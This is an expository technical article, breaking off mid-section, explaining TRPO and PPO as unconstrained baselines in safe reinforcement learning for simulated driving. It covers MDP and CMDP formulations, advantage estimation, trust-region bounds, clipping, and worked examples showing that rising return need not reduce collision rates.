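# TRPO and PPO as unconstrained baselines in safe reinforcement learning for driving

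## Driving as a reinforcement learning problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. Two standard algorithms, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO, 2015) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO, 2017), train a policy, a rule for choosing actions, to earn as much reward as possible on average. Neither includes a separate limit on how often something bad may happen. "Safe" reinforcement learning methods for cars do include such a limit, so researchers who design them also run TRPO and PPO for comparison, as unconstrained baselines. The difference in results should show what the safety limit changes.

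Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BAP-SRL*, compared TRPO and PPO with constrained methods at a simulated city intersection. Cars trained with TRPO and PPO collided in 30.5 and 44 per cent of test episodes respectively, but when they did get across, they were faster than cars trained with any constrained method. Cars trained with the study's proposed constrained method collided in 9 per cent of episodes, although some older constrained methods did no better than the baselines. To interpret these figures, one has to know what each algorithm was maximising, which requires expressing the driving task mathematically.

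### The intersection as a Markov decision process

Suppose that a car driven by a learned policy, called the ego vehicle, approaches an intersection where a cyclist is about to run a red light and cross its path. Another car follows one metre behind. Braking hard risks a rear-end collision, and holding speed risks hitting the cyclist. This simplifies a scene that Lian and colleagues built, which also has a third car alongside.

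The usual model for such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how states follow one another, a reward function and a discount factor. In the example:

- The **state** $s$ is a list of numbers that describes the scene at one moment. It holds the ego vehicle's speed, its sideways drift from the planned path and its heading error. For each other road user it holds the type (pedestrian, two-wheeler or vehicle), the relative position and the relative velocity. A few points on the road ahead complete the list.
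- The **action** $a$ is a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, one for acceleration or braking and one for steering. The policy picks a new pair 20 times a second.
- The **transition probability** $P(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the chance of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The algorithm never sees this function and only experiences its results.
- The **reward** $R(s,a)$ is a single number for each step. The intersection study pays the car at each step for driving near a target speed, adds 100 points for reaching the destination and subtracts 100 for a collision, among other terms.

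"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The state therefore includes velocities, because position alone would not show whether the cyclist is approaching. The assumption holds only roughly here, because the simulated cyclist has a randomly drawn, hidden intention to rush, yield or hesitate. A hesitating cyclist first slows down and then accelerates across, so for a moment nothing in the state distinguishes them from a yielding one. Strictly, this makes the task a partially observed MDP, but studies of this kind usually treat the state as complete.

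An episode is one attempt at the crossing. It starts with the car on its approach and ends when the car arrives or collides. What the algorithm tries to maximise is the return, the discounted sum of the rewards in an episode. From time $t$ onwards it is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a sense of its size: with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. Discounting therefore favours policies that finish sooner. It also sets a rough horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, beyond which rewards count for little.

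At 20 decisions a second, a discount factor of 0.99 would give an effective horizon of five seconds. Discounting would then reduce a 100-point reward for reaching a destination 15 seconds away to about 5 points, but a 100-point collision penalty two seconds away only to about 67.

### Policy gradients and the advantage

A policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ gives a probability distribution over actions in each state, where $\theta$ denotes the parameters of a neural network. In the intersection study, the network outputs the centre of a bell curve for acceleration and another for steering, and the car draws its action from those curves during training. This randomness makes the car try different actions, which it needs to do because the algorithm can learn only about actions the car has tried.

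Two further quantities describe how good a situation is. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ if the car follows policy $\pi$ from there on. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the car first takes action $a$ and only then follows the policy. Their difference is the advantage:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Suppose the value is 20 points when the cyclist appears. If easing off the accelerator has an expected return of 26, its advantage is 6, and if accelerating has an expected return of 5, its advantage is −15. The advantage compares an action with the policy's average behaviour in the same state, so an action can have a positive advantage in a bad situation because the alternatives are worse.

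TRPO and PPO both belong to the policy gradient family, which improves a policy by nudging $\theta$ in the direction that raises the expected return. In the form that Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, use, that direction is

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

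The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the change in parameters that would make the action just taken more likely. The advantage multiplies it. A step along $g$ therefore makes better-than-average actions more probable and worse-than-average actions less probable, in proportion to how much better or worse they were. (Murphy multiplies each term by a further $\gamma^t$, which the exact gradient of a discounted return requires. Schulman and colleagues leave it out because they treat $\gamma$ as a device for reducing noise and not as part of the goal.)

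The formula would still be correct on average with the whole return in place of the advantage, but it would be very noisy, since the return after one action depends on every later action and on what the cyclist does. Subtracting $V^\pi(s)$ from the return removes much of this noise. The average stays the same because the action probabilities in a state always sum to one, so a term that does not depend on the action adds nothing to the average gradient.

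The true advantage is unknown, and the algorithm has to estimate it from recorded driving. It trains a second network, the critic, to approximate the value function, and computes at each step the error

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

This is the difference between what the critic predicted and what one more step of experience suggests. It is already a crude estimate of the advantage. Generalised advantage estimation, the method that Schulman and colleagues analysed, adds up the later errors as well, with weights that shrink over time:

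$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, trades bias against variance. At $\lambda = 0$ the estimate uses only the next step and relies on the critic for everything after it. It varies little between episodes but is biased, meaning wrong on average, wherever the critic is wrong. At $\lambda = 1$ the sum equals the recorded return minus $V(s_t)$, so an inaccurate critic causes no bias, but the estimate includes all the noise from later traffic. Values in between give a weighted average of estimates based on one step, two steps and so on.

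Suppose a car accelerates towards the cyclist and hits him two seconds, or 40 steps, later. If the critic has not yet learned that this situation is dangerous, the large negative error appears only at the crash. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the weight of that error in the estimate for the decision to accelerate is zero at $\lambda = 0$, about 0.09 at $\lambda = 0.95$ and 0.67 at $\lambda = 1$. Once the critic has learned to assign a low value to the approach, the error appears earlier and a small $\lambda$ does less harm.

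Schulman and colleagues trained simulated robots to walk and stand up, using TRPO for the policy updates. They usually got the best results with $\lambda$ between 0.9 and 0.99, and reported that $\lambda = 0$ caused too much bias and poor performance. Their robots made 100 decisions a second, so this range may not apply exactly to a car that makes 20.

### A penalty in the reward or a limit on cost

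The formulation so far does not treat a collision as a different kind of event from a slow crossing. There are two common ways to express safety, and the simpler is to subtract a penalty from the reward. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that many driving studies subtract a fixed amount for any collision. A scrape at walking pace then receives the same penalty as striking a pedestrian at speed. Some studies scale the penalty with the square of the speed at impact. Others also penalise near misses based on the time to collision, which is the time left before two road users would collide if neither changed course.

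The size of the penalty remains a difficulty in all of these, because it has meaning only relative to the other terms. Abouelazm and colleagues cite an example from Knox and colleagues in which a stationary obstacle blocks the road and the reward function penalises the car for every moment without progress. If the wait is long enough, crashing brings a smaller total penalty than waiting. For illustration, if each idle step loses 1 point and a crash loses 100, then without discounting, crashing becomes the better option after 100 steps, or five seconds at 20 steps a second. A policy that crashes in this situation has correctly maximised its return, so the fault lies in the reward function.

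The alternative is to keep unsafe events out of the trade by recording them in a separate signal, the cost. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds to the MDP one or more cost functions $C_k(s,a)$ and a limit $d_k$ for each. The task becomes

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_k(\pi) \le d_k \;\text{ for every cost } k$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ over a whole episode. $J_k(\pi)$ is the same kind of quantity for the cost: the expected value of $c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \dots$, with $c_t$ standing for the value of $C_k$ at step $t$.

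The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected costs all stay within their limits. In the example, one cost could cover the cyclist and another the following car. If hitting the cyclist has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and costs are not discounted, a limit of 0.05 allows such a collision in at most 5 per cent of episodes. With discounting, a late collision adds less to the expected cost, so the same limit allows more of them.

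Lian and colleagues argue for the constrained form, saying that a single reward mixes up the task with the safety requirement, which can lead to dangerous risk-taking. A designer who uses a penalty chooses its size and finds out the collision rate after training. With a cost limit, the designer instead chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm has to find the matching penalty, often through a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on the cost that rises while the cost exceeds its limit. An acceptable rate is easier to defend than a penalty size, but the designer still has to decide what counts as a cost. The limit also applies to an average over episodes, so a collision can still happen in any one of them, and training may not find a policy that respects the limit.

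Under this distinction, an algorithm is "unconstrained" if it has no cost limit. TRPO does solve a constrained problem at every update, but that constraint restricts how far the new policy may move from the old one, not collisions. An unconstrained algorithm can still be penalized for unsafe driving through its reward. In the intersection study, Lian and colleagues list TRPO and PPO as unconstrained, yet the reward function contains the 100-point collision penalty and a further penalty for risky situations. Their study therefore compares a reward that already discourages collisions with the same kind of reward plus cost limits, and cannot show how a car would drive if its training ignored safety altogether.

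### Mixed traffic, CARLA and the usual measures

Mixed traffic here means automated vehicles sharing the road with human-driven vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Some papers use the term only for automated and human-driven cars. The difference matters when comparing results, because a cyclist who ignores a red light presents a different problem from a driver who keeps to a lane.

Trial and error around real cyclists would be too dangerous, so the training takes place in simulation. CARLA (Car Learning to Act) is an open-source driving simulator that runs on the Unreal game engine. Its server calculates the vehicle physics and draws the scene, while a client runs the driving policy and sets up the traffic. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveyed around 100 papers that use CARLA. More than 80 per cent relied on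 model-free methods, such as PPO, which learn from experience without building a model of how the traffic behaves.

CARLA can give the policy camera and laser-scanner data or the exact position of every road user. Lian and colleagues used exact positions, so the policy received the location of even a cyclist hidden behind a van. The collisions in the study therefore come from decisions and control rather than faulty perception.

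The collision rate is the percentage of evaluation episodes that end in a collision:

$$\text{CR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}(\text{collision}_i) \times 100\%$$

where $N$ is the number of episodes and the indicator $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if episode $i$ ended in a collision and 0 otherwise. The success rate normally means the percentage of episodes in which the car reaches its destination. The two need not add up to 100, since in some set-ups a car can also run out of time or leave the road. Neither takes account of how severe a collision was.

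Average speed is the mean speed over an episode, including episodes that end badly. Lian and colleagues also report the time to goal, but only for successful episodes. A policy that rushes at every gap and hits half the cyclists can score very well on time to goal, because the average excludes its crashes. Speed figures therefore mean little without the collision rate, which is itself less certain when measured over fewer episodes. If the true rate is 40 per cent, a test of 100 episodes has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a gap of a few points between two algorithms may be chance.

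## How trust region policy optimisation works

A policy gradient gives a direction in which to change the network's parameters, but no distance. It is calculated for the policy that collected the data, and becomes less accurate as the parameters move away from that policy. In supervised learning, an overlong step does limited harm because the labelled examples are fixed, so the next step uses the same examples and can correct it. A reinforcement learning policy, however, collects its own data. Suppose that one overlong update makes the ego vehicle accelerate hard in every state, so that its next episodes all end in a crash a few metres into the intersection. The algorithm then has to compute its next gradient from recordings that contain almost nothing about yielding to a cyclist or leaving the intersection.

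Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, describe such collapses as a known weakness of neural network policies. Berducci (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, warns that even a slight change in the parameters can affect performance unexpectedly. Very short steps would avoid the problem but would require far more simulated driving. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, propose measuring each step by how much it changes the policy's behaviour, and taking the longest step that keeps this change under a fixed limit. They start from an exact formula for the difference between two policies, replace the part the algorithm cannot compute, and bound the resulting error.

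### From an exact identity to the surrogate objective

Let $\pi$ be the old policy and $\pi'$ a candidate for the new one. The performance-difference identity, which goes back to work by Kakade and Langford in 2002, is

$$J(\pi') = J(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t A^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

When the new policy $\pi'$ drives, the discounted sum of its actions' advantages under the old policy $\pi$ equals, on average, the gain in return, $J(\pi') - J(\pi)$. This follows because $A^\pi(s_t,a_t)$ equals, on average, $r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)$. In the discounted sum, every value after $V^\pi(s_0)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. The remaining terms are $-V^\pi(s_0)$, which averages $-J(\pi)$, and the discounted rewards, whose sum averages $J(\pi')$.

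Grouping the sum by state instead of by time gives

$$J(\pi') = J(\pi) + \sum_s \rho_{\pi'}(s) \sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\, A^{\pi}(s,a)$$

where $\rho_{\pi'}(s)$ is how often the new policy visits state $s$, with later visits discounted. If the new policy had a non-negative expected advantage in every state, its return could not be lower. With estimated advantages and a neural network, some states will almost always come out negative, and the result then depends on how often the car visits them. To find out, the algorithm would have to drive with every candidate policy.

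Schulman and colleagues replace the new policy's visits with the old policy's, which the recordings already contain. The result is the surrogate objective:

$$L_\pi(\pi') = J(\pi) + \sum_s \rho_{\pi}(s) \sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\, A^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The recorded actions also come from the old policy, so the algorithm weights each one by the probability ratio $\pi'(a \mid s)/\pi(a \mid s)$. If the old policy chose an action with probability 0.2 and the candidate policy chooses it with probability 0.3, each recorded instance gets a weight of 1.5.

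The surrogate does not account for how changing the policy changes the situations the car encounters. A car that approaches the junction faster will meet the cyclist at closer range, but the surrogate scores the faster approach as if the distances were unchanged. This hardly matters for very small policy changes, because $L_\pi$ and $J$ have the same value and gradient at the old policy, so a sufficiently small step that raises one also raises the other. Deciding how small the step must be requires a measure of the policy change and a bound on the error.

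### The lower bound and the limit that replaced it

Distance between parameters is a poor measure. Ivanov (2019), in *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, gives the standard example of two bell curves whose centres lie one unit apart. If both curves are very wide, they are almost the same distribution, and if both are narrow, they barely overlap, although the parameters differ by the same amount in each case. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the distributions themselves:

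$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}\right]$$

It is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical and grows as they separate. In terms of this measure, Schulman and colleagues proved that

$$J(\pi') \ge L_\pi(\pi') - C \max_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi'(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state.

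In one proof in "Trust Region Policy Optimization", the old and new policies drive with the same random numbers, so in any state they choose different actions with probability at most $\alpha$. The surrogate is correct for the first disagreement because both cars have passed through the same states until then. Its error comes from later disagreements, and the probability of at least two disagreements is of order $\alpha^2$. The KL divergence can replace $\alpha^2$ in the error bound because it is never smaller than $\alpha^2$. The possible gain is proportional to $\alpha$, so it outweighs the error when the policy change is small.

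Monotonic improvement follows directly. Write $M(\pi')$ for the right-hand side of the bound. If the new policy is the same as the old one, the penalty vanishes and $M(\pi) = J(\pi)$. An algorithm that picks the $\pi'$ with the highest $M$ therefore obtains

$$J(\pi') \ge M(\pi') \ge M(\pi) = J(\pi)$$

Repeating this step produces a sequence of policies whose expected return never falls.

The penalty makes the steps too short to be useful, however. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the coefficient $C$ is 39,600 times $\epsilon$. A KL divergence of 0.01 in every state then costs $396\epsilon$, whereas a change of that size can raise the surrogate by at most about $14\epsilon$. The gain can exceed the penalty only when the divergence is below roughly 0.000013. Schulman and colleagues also found it hard to choose a smaller coefficient that worked reliably. They replaced the penalty with a limit $\delta$:

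$$\max_{\theta}\; L_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_{\theta}(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big] \le \delta$$

The average is over the states the old policy visited. The trust region is the set of policies that satisfy the constraint, and the algorithm relies on the surrogate within that region.

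### One update

The algorithm solves this problem approximately, in six steps:

1. The current policy drives for a batch of episodes, and the algorithm estimates the advantage of every recorded action.
2. It computes $g$, the gradient of the surrogate. At the current parameters this is the ordinary policy gradient.
3. It approximates the average KL divergence near the current parameters. Both the divergence and its first derivatives are zero there, so the leading term is quadratic: $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^{\mathsf T} F \Delta\theta$. The matrix $F$ of second derivatives, the Fisher information matrix, shows how strongly each combination of parameter changes alters the action probabilities.
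4. It looks for the direction that raises the surrogate most for a given divergence. This is $x = F^{-1}g$, which the algorithm finds by solving $Fx = g$.
5. It sets the step length to $\beta = \sqrt{2\delta / x^{\mathsf T} F x}$, the value at which the quadratic approximation $\tfrac{1}{2}\beta^2 x^{\mathsf T} F x$ equals $\delta$.
6. It tries the new parameters $\theta_{\text{old}} + \beta x$ and recomputes the surrogate and the average divergence on the recorded data, now without the approximations. If the surrogate has not improved or the divergence exceeds $\delta$, it shortens the step by a constant factor and tries again.

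The fourth step needs a special method because $F$ is so large. One network in the 2015 experiments had 33,500 parameters, which gives a matrix of more than a billion entries. The conjugate gradient method solves $Fx = g$ without storing $F$. It uses only products of $F$ with a vector, and it improves its estimate of $x$ with each one. Each product takes about as much computation as a gradient. Schulman and colleagues found that ten iterations were enough, and that a tenth of the data was enough to compute the products.

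Kakade had proposed the direction $x$ as the natural policy gradient more than a decade before TRPO. That method usually uses a fixed step-size coefficient, whereas TRPO recalculates the length at every update and then checks it with the backtracking line search in the last step. Without this search, the algorithm occasionally took large steps that caused what Schulman and colleagues call a "catastrophic degradation of performance".

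### A Gaussian policy for acceleration

Suppose that the policy draws its acceleration from a bell curve with centre $\mu$ and a fixed spread (standard deviation) $\sigma$. An update moves the centre by $\Delta\mu$. For two such curves, the general formula in *A Stochastic Trust-Region Framework for Policy Optimization* (2019) reduces to

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{(\Delta\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives a maximum shift of $\sigma\sqrt{2\delta}$, which is about $0.14\sigma$ for $\delta = 0.01$, the value used in the original experiments. If $\sigma$ is 0.3 on the acceleration scale from −1 to 1, one update can move the centre from 0.20 to about 0.24. By the calculation above, the strict penalty would allow a shift of at most about $0.005\sigma$, so the practical algorithm takes steps up to 28 times as long as the theory justifies.

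The six steps give the same result. If $\mu$ is the only parameter, then $F = 1/\sigma^2$ and $x = \sigma^2 g$, so the full step $\beta x$ has length $\sigma\sqrt{2\delta}$ whatever the size of $g$, and only the sign of $g$ affects the step. A weak, noisy gradient therefore leads to as long a step as a strong one, unless the line search shortens it. A real policy network has many parameters, and the KL limit is shared between acceleration and steering and across all the states in the batch. The full step still has the same approximate KL divergence however large the gradient is.

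The limit applies to each update separately, so it does not restrict how far the final policy can be from the first. After each update, the new policy becomes the reference for the next, and the trust region moves with it. Ten full steps in the same direction shift the centre by $1.4\sigma$, and a hundred shift it by $14\sigma$.

### What breaks the guarantee

The practical algorithm departs from the proof in several places. Most obviously, it replaces the penalty with a limit $\delta$, so the new policy no longer maximises a lower bound on its return. A step can therefore raise the surrogate and stay within the limit but still reduce the true return.

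The constraint also averages over states, whereas the proof uses the state with the largest change. Schulman and colleagues made this substitution because a separate constraint for every state is impractical. The difference could matter for driving if, for example, encounters with a cyclist make up 1 per cent of the recorded states. If the policy changed only in those states, the divergence there could reach 1.0 while the average stayed at 0.01. In the Gaussian example, the centre could then shift by $1.4\sigma$ in a single update. With $\sigma = 0.3$, that is the difference between gentle braking at −0.2 and gentle acceleration at 0.2. A neural network rarely changes in such an isolated way, but the constraint does not rule it out. Schulman and colleagues compared the average with the maximum only on balancing a pole on a cart, the one task where the maximum was tractable. The version with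 the maximum learned somewhat more slowly but otherwise behaved similarly, which is weak evidence that the average is adequate for rare, dangerous states in traffic.

A third gap is that the proof assumes exact advantages, while the algorithm estimates them from a limited number of episodes. The line search cannot detect errors in these estimates because it tests the candidate policy on the same recordings and estimates. The linear and quadratic approximations and the unfinished conjugate gradient solution add smaller errors. Ivanov concludes that the algorithm only resembles the procedure that has the guarantee.

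Later theory recovered a weaker assurance. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) derived a limit on the return that one TRPO update can lose, and Achiam and colleagues gave it in this form:

$$J(\pi_{k+1}) - J(\pi_k) \ge -\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon'}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon'$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected advantage. This result holds for the average divergence, so it justifies that substitution in principle. It assumes that the update solves the constrained problem exactly, and the bound is again very loose. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, it permits a loss of up to $1{,}400\,\epsilon'$ in one update. Even if $\epsilon'$ were only 0.1 points, that would be 140 points, more than the intersection study's reward for reaching the destination. A user also can't readily check the figure, because, as *Align and Filter*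 (2026) points out, a maximum of this kind is hard to evaluate.

The case for TRPO therefore rests mainly on experiments. Schulman and colleagues trained simulated robots to swim, hop and walk, with five runs per method. TRPO learned all three gaits, while the natural policy gradient, even with the best step size found in a search, never produced a hop or walk that moved forward. They also trained networks to play seven Atari games from screen images, with mixed results. On Breakout, the two versions of TRPO scored 10.8 and 34.2, against 168 for an earlier method, deep Q-learning, but on Q\*bert the better version scored 7,732.5 against 1,952. They ran each game only once and noted that scores varied substantially between runs. Overall, they found that TRPO "tends to give monotonic improvement", an observation about reward curves. New methods still build on the bound. *Generalized Proximal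 Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, applies it to training language models, and *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) also builds on it, noting that the guarantee holds for either direction of the KL divergence.

### Why monotonic improvement does not mean safety

Some papers describe TRPO in terms of safety. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for example, credits it with "safe improvement steps", meaning updates that guarantee better performance. In a paper about cars, a reader could easily take "safe", "trust region" and "monotonic improvement" to mean that the vehicle becomes less dangerous, or at least no more dangerous, as training proceeds.

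Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019) argue in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* that if the first policy is safe and no update makes performance worse, all later policies will be safe too. They state that this depends on the reward encoding the danger completely, so that dangerous behaviour always produces low return. A threshold on return then works as a threshold on safety.

A car with one decision to make shows what happens when the condition fails. It reaches a junction and can either go or wait. If it goes, it gets across quickly with probability 0.9, for 100 points, and collides with probability 0.1, for −100 points. The expected return of going is 80 points. If it waits, it always gets across safely, but the delay reduces its return to 60 points. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy goes. Then

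$$J = 60 + 20p, \qquad \text{collision probability} = 0.1p$$

The advantage of going is $20(1-p)$, which is positive for every $p$ below 1, so every update makes going more likely. The table shows the course of training starting from $p = 0.2$, assuming the advantages are exact and each update uses the full limit of $\delta = 0.01$.

| Updates completed | Probability of going | Expected return | Collision probability |
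|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 64.0 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 0.26 | 65.2 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 0.53 | 70.7 | 5.3% |
| 11 | 0.89 | 77.9 | 8.9% |

Return rises at every update, but the collision probability more than quadruples. Approximation error does not cause this. With only one decision per episode, the policy cannot change which states the car visits, so the surrogate equals the true return and the improvement is certain. The reward already includes a collision penalty. A penalty above 300 points would make waiting the better choice, but that would change the reward rather than the update rule.

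A trust region limits how fast a policy can become more dangerous, but the reward determines whether it does. In this example, a KL limit of 0.01 means that $p$ can change by at most about 7 percentage points per update, so the collision probability can rise by at most 0.7 points. Achiam and colleagues prove a general bound on how much any cost can increase when the policy changes by a given amount. Reducing $\delta$ to a quarter would halve the steps, and the car would reach nearly the same collision probability in about twice as many updates.

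Slow change could be valuable for a car that learns on real roads, since engineers might notice a dangerous trend and stop training. Papini and colleagues distinguish this from training in simulation, where only the final policy has to be safe. The driving baselines train in simulation, and their collision rates describe only the final policy. The argument would also fail for them because it assumes a safe starting policy, and a policy with random parameters does not drive safely.

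Achiam and colleagues observed the conflict between return and safety in TRPO when testing CPO, a constrained method derived from it. In one task, simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred a cost for leaving a safe area narrower than the circle. Robots trained with unconstrained TRPO learned to run outside the safe area. In *Embedding Safety into RL*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024) later proposed changing how TRPO measures the distance between policies, adding a term that grows to infinity as a policy approaches its cost limit. In theory, a trust region under that measure contains only safe policies if training starts from a safe policy.

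## How proximal policy optimisation works

TRPO makes one careful update from each batch of driving data, using Fisher matrix products, the conjugate gradient method and a line search, and then collects a new batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, list further drawbacks: TRPO does not work with networks that contain random noise, such as dropout, or with a policy and critic that share parameters. They wanted an algorithm that was as stable and data-efficient as TRPO but used only ordinary (first-order) gradients.

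PPO gets more from each batch by taking many gradient steps on it instead of one. Schulman and colleagues report that repeated steps on the plain policy gradient objective often caused destructively large updates. PPO therefore keeps TRPO's probability ratio, drops the KL constraint, and changes the surrogate objective so that moving the ratio far from 1 brings no further gain.

### The clipped objective

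Let $w_t(\theta)$ be the probability ratio, new policy over old, for the action recorded at step $t$. PPO maximises

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(w_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\;\; \text{clip}(w_t(\theta),\, 1-\kappa,\, 1+\kappa)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

The clip function replaces any ratio below $1-\kappa$ with $1-\kappa$ and any above $1+\kappa$ with $1+\kappa$. Most papers write the clip range $\kappa$ as $\epsilon$ and set it to about 0.2, so moving the ratio outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 does not increase the objective further.

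Suppose that easing off the accelerator had an advantage of +2 in one recorded state, and that accelerating had an advantage of −2 in another. After a few gradient steps, each action may have become more probable (ratio 1.3) or less probable (ratio 0.7):

| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | none |
| 0.7 | +2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | raises the ratio |
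| 1.3 | −2 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 | lowers the ratio |
| 0.7 | −2 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | none |

In the first row, the good action has already become 30 per cent more probable. The minimum is the clipped term, which is constant, so this sample contributes no gradient. The same happens in the last row, where a bad action has already become 30 per cent less probable.

In the two middle rows, a good action has mistakenly become less probable, or a bad one more probable. This can happen because all states share one network, so a step that improves the policy in one state can worsen it in another. Here the unclipped term is the smaller of the two, so the minimum selects it and its gradient can still correct the mistake. Clipping alone would replace 1.4 with a constant 1.6 in the second row, and the sample would no longer influence the update even though the policy needed correcting. Wang, He and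 colleagues (2019) tested clipping alone in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* and found that it performed extremely badly.

Taking the minimum also makes $L^{\text{CLIP}}$ a lower bound on the unclipped surrogate. This is much weaker than TRPO's lower bound on the return, because the surrogate can be wrong.

### The adaptive penalty

The 2017 paper includes a second variant, which subtracts a penalty for policy change:

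$$L^{\text{KLPEN}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[w_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t - \eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

After each update, the algorithm measures the average divergence. It halves the coefficient $\eta$ if the divergence is below the target divided by 1.5, and doubles it if the divergence is above 1.5 times the target. With a target of 0.01, these thresholds are about 0.0067 and 0.015. The new coefficient applies only from the next update, so a single update can still overshoot the target. PPO-Lagrangian, a constrained method, applies similar feedback to the cost assigned to unsafe driving.

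Schulman and colleagues compared the variants on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping scored 0.82 with a range of 0.2, 0.76 with 0.1 and 0.70 with 0.3. The best adaptive penalty scored 0.74 and the best fixed penalty 0.72. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the score was −0.39, mainly because of a result far below the random policy's on HalfCheetah, a task with a running robot. The gaps between the versions with clipping or a penalty are modest for 21 runs, but they favoured clipping. "PPO" alone now normally means the clipped version.

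### The training loop

One iteration of PPO runs as follows:

1. Several copies of the current policy drive in parallel for a fixed number of steps. The algorithm stores the states, the actions, the rewards and the probability of each action.
2. It estimates the advantages with generalised advantage estimation, cut off at the end of each recording. These estimates stay fixed for the rest of the iteration.
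3. It divides the recordings into minibatches and takes one gradient step on each, usually with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter.
4. It repeats this for several passes over the whole batch, called epochs.
5. The resulting policy becomes the old policy for the next iteration, which starts with fresh driving.

If the policy and critic share a network, the gradient steps have to train both at once. The full objective is then

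$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[L_t^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) - b_1\big(V_\theta(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}}\big)^2 + b_2\, H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

The middle term is the value loss, the squared error of the critic against a target computed from the recorded rewards. The last term is a bonus for entropy $H$, which measures how random the choice of action is. Rewarding entropy discourages the policy from settling on one behaviour before it has tried others. For a bell-curve policy, entropy depends only on the spread. Lian and colleagues use one learned spread per control that is the same in every state, so an entropy bonus in their set-up would increase the car's random variation both on an empty road and beside a cyclist. The original robot experiments used separate networks for the policy and critic, and no entropy bonus.

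### Why clipping does not bound the policy change

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) states that clipping is "not a hard trust region or a safety guarantee". Once clipping takes effect, a sample no longer pushes its own action's probability further, but other samples can still change that probability.

The TRPO example, in which a car must either go or wait, illustrates this. The car initially goes with probability 0.20, and the advantage is 16 points for going and −4 for waiting. With a clip range of 0.2, the samples in which the car went stop contributing a gradient once the probability of going reaches 0.24. The samples in which it waited still contribute one until the probability of waiting has fallen from 0.80 to 0.64, so they push the probability of going up to 0.36. The probability ratio for going is then 1.8, well outside the clip range,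 and the KL divergence is 0.061, about six times the TRPO limit in the same example.

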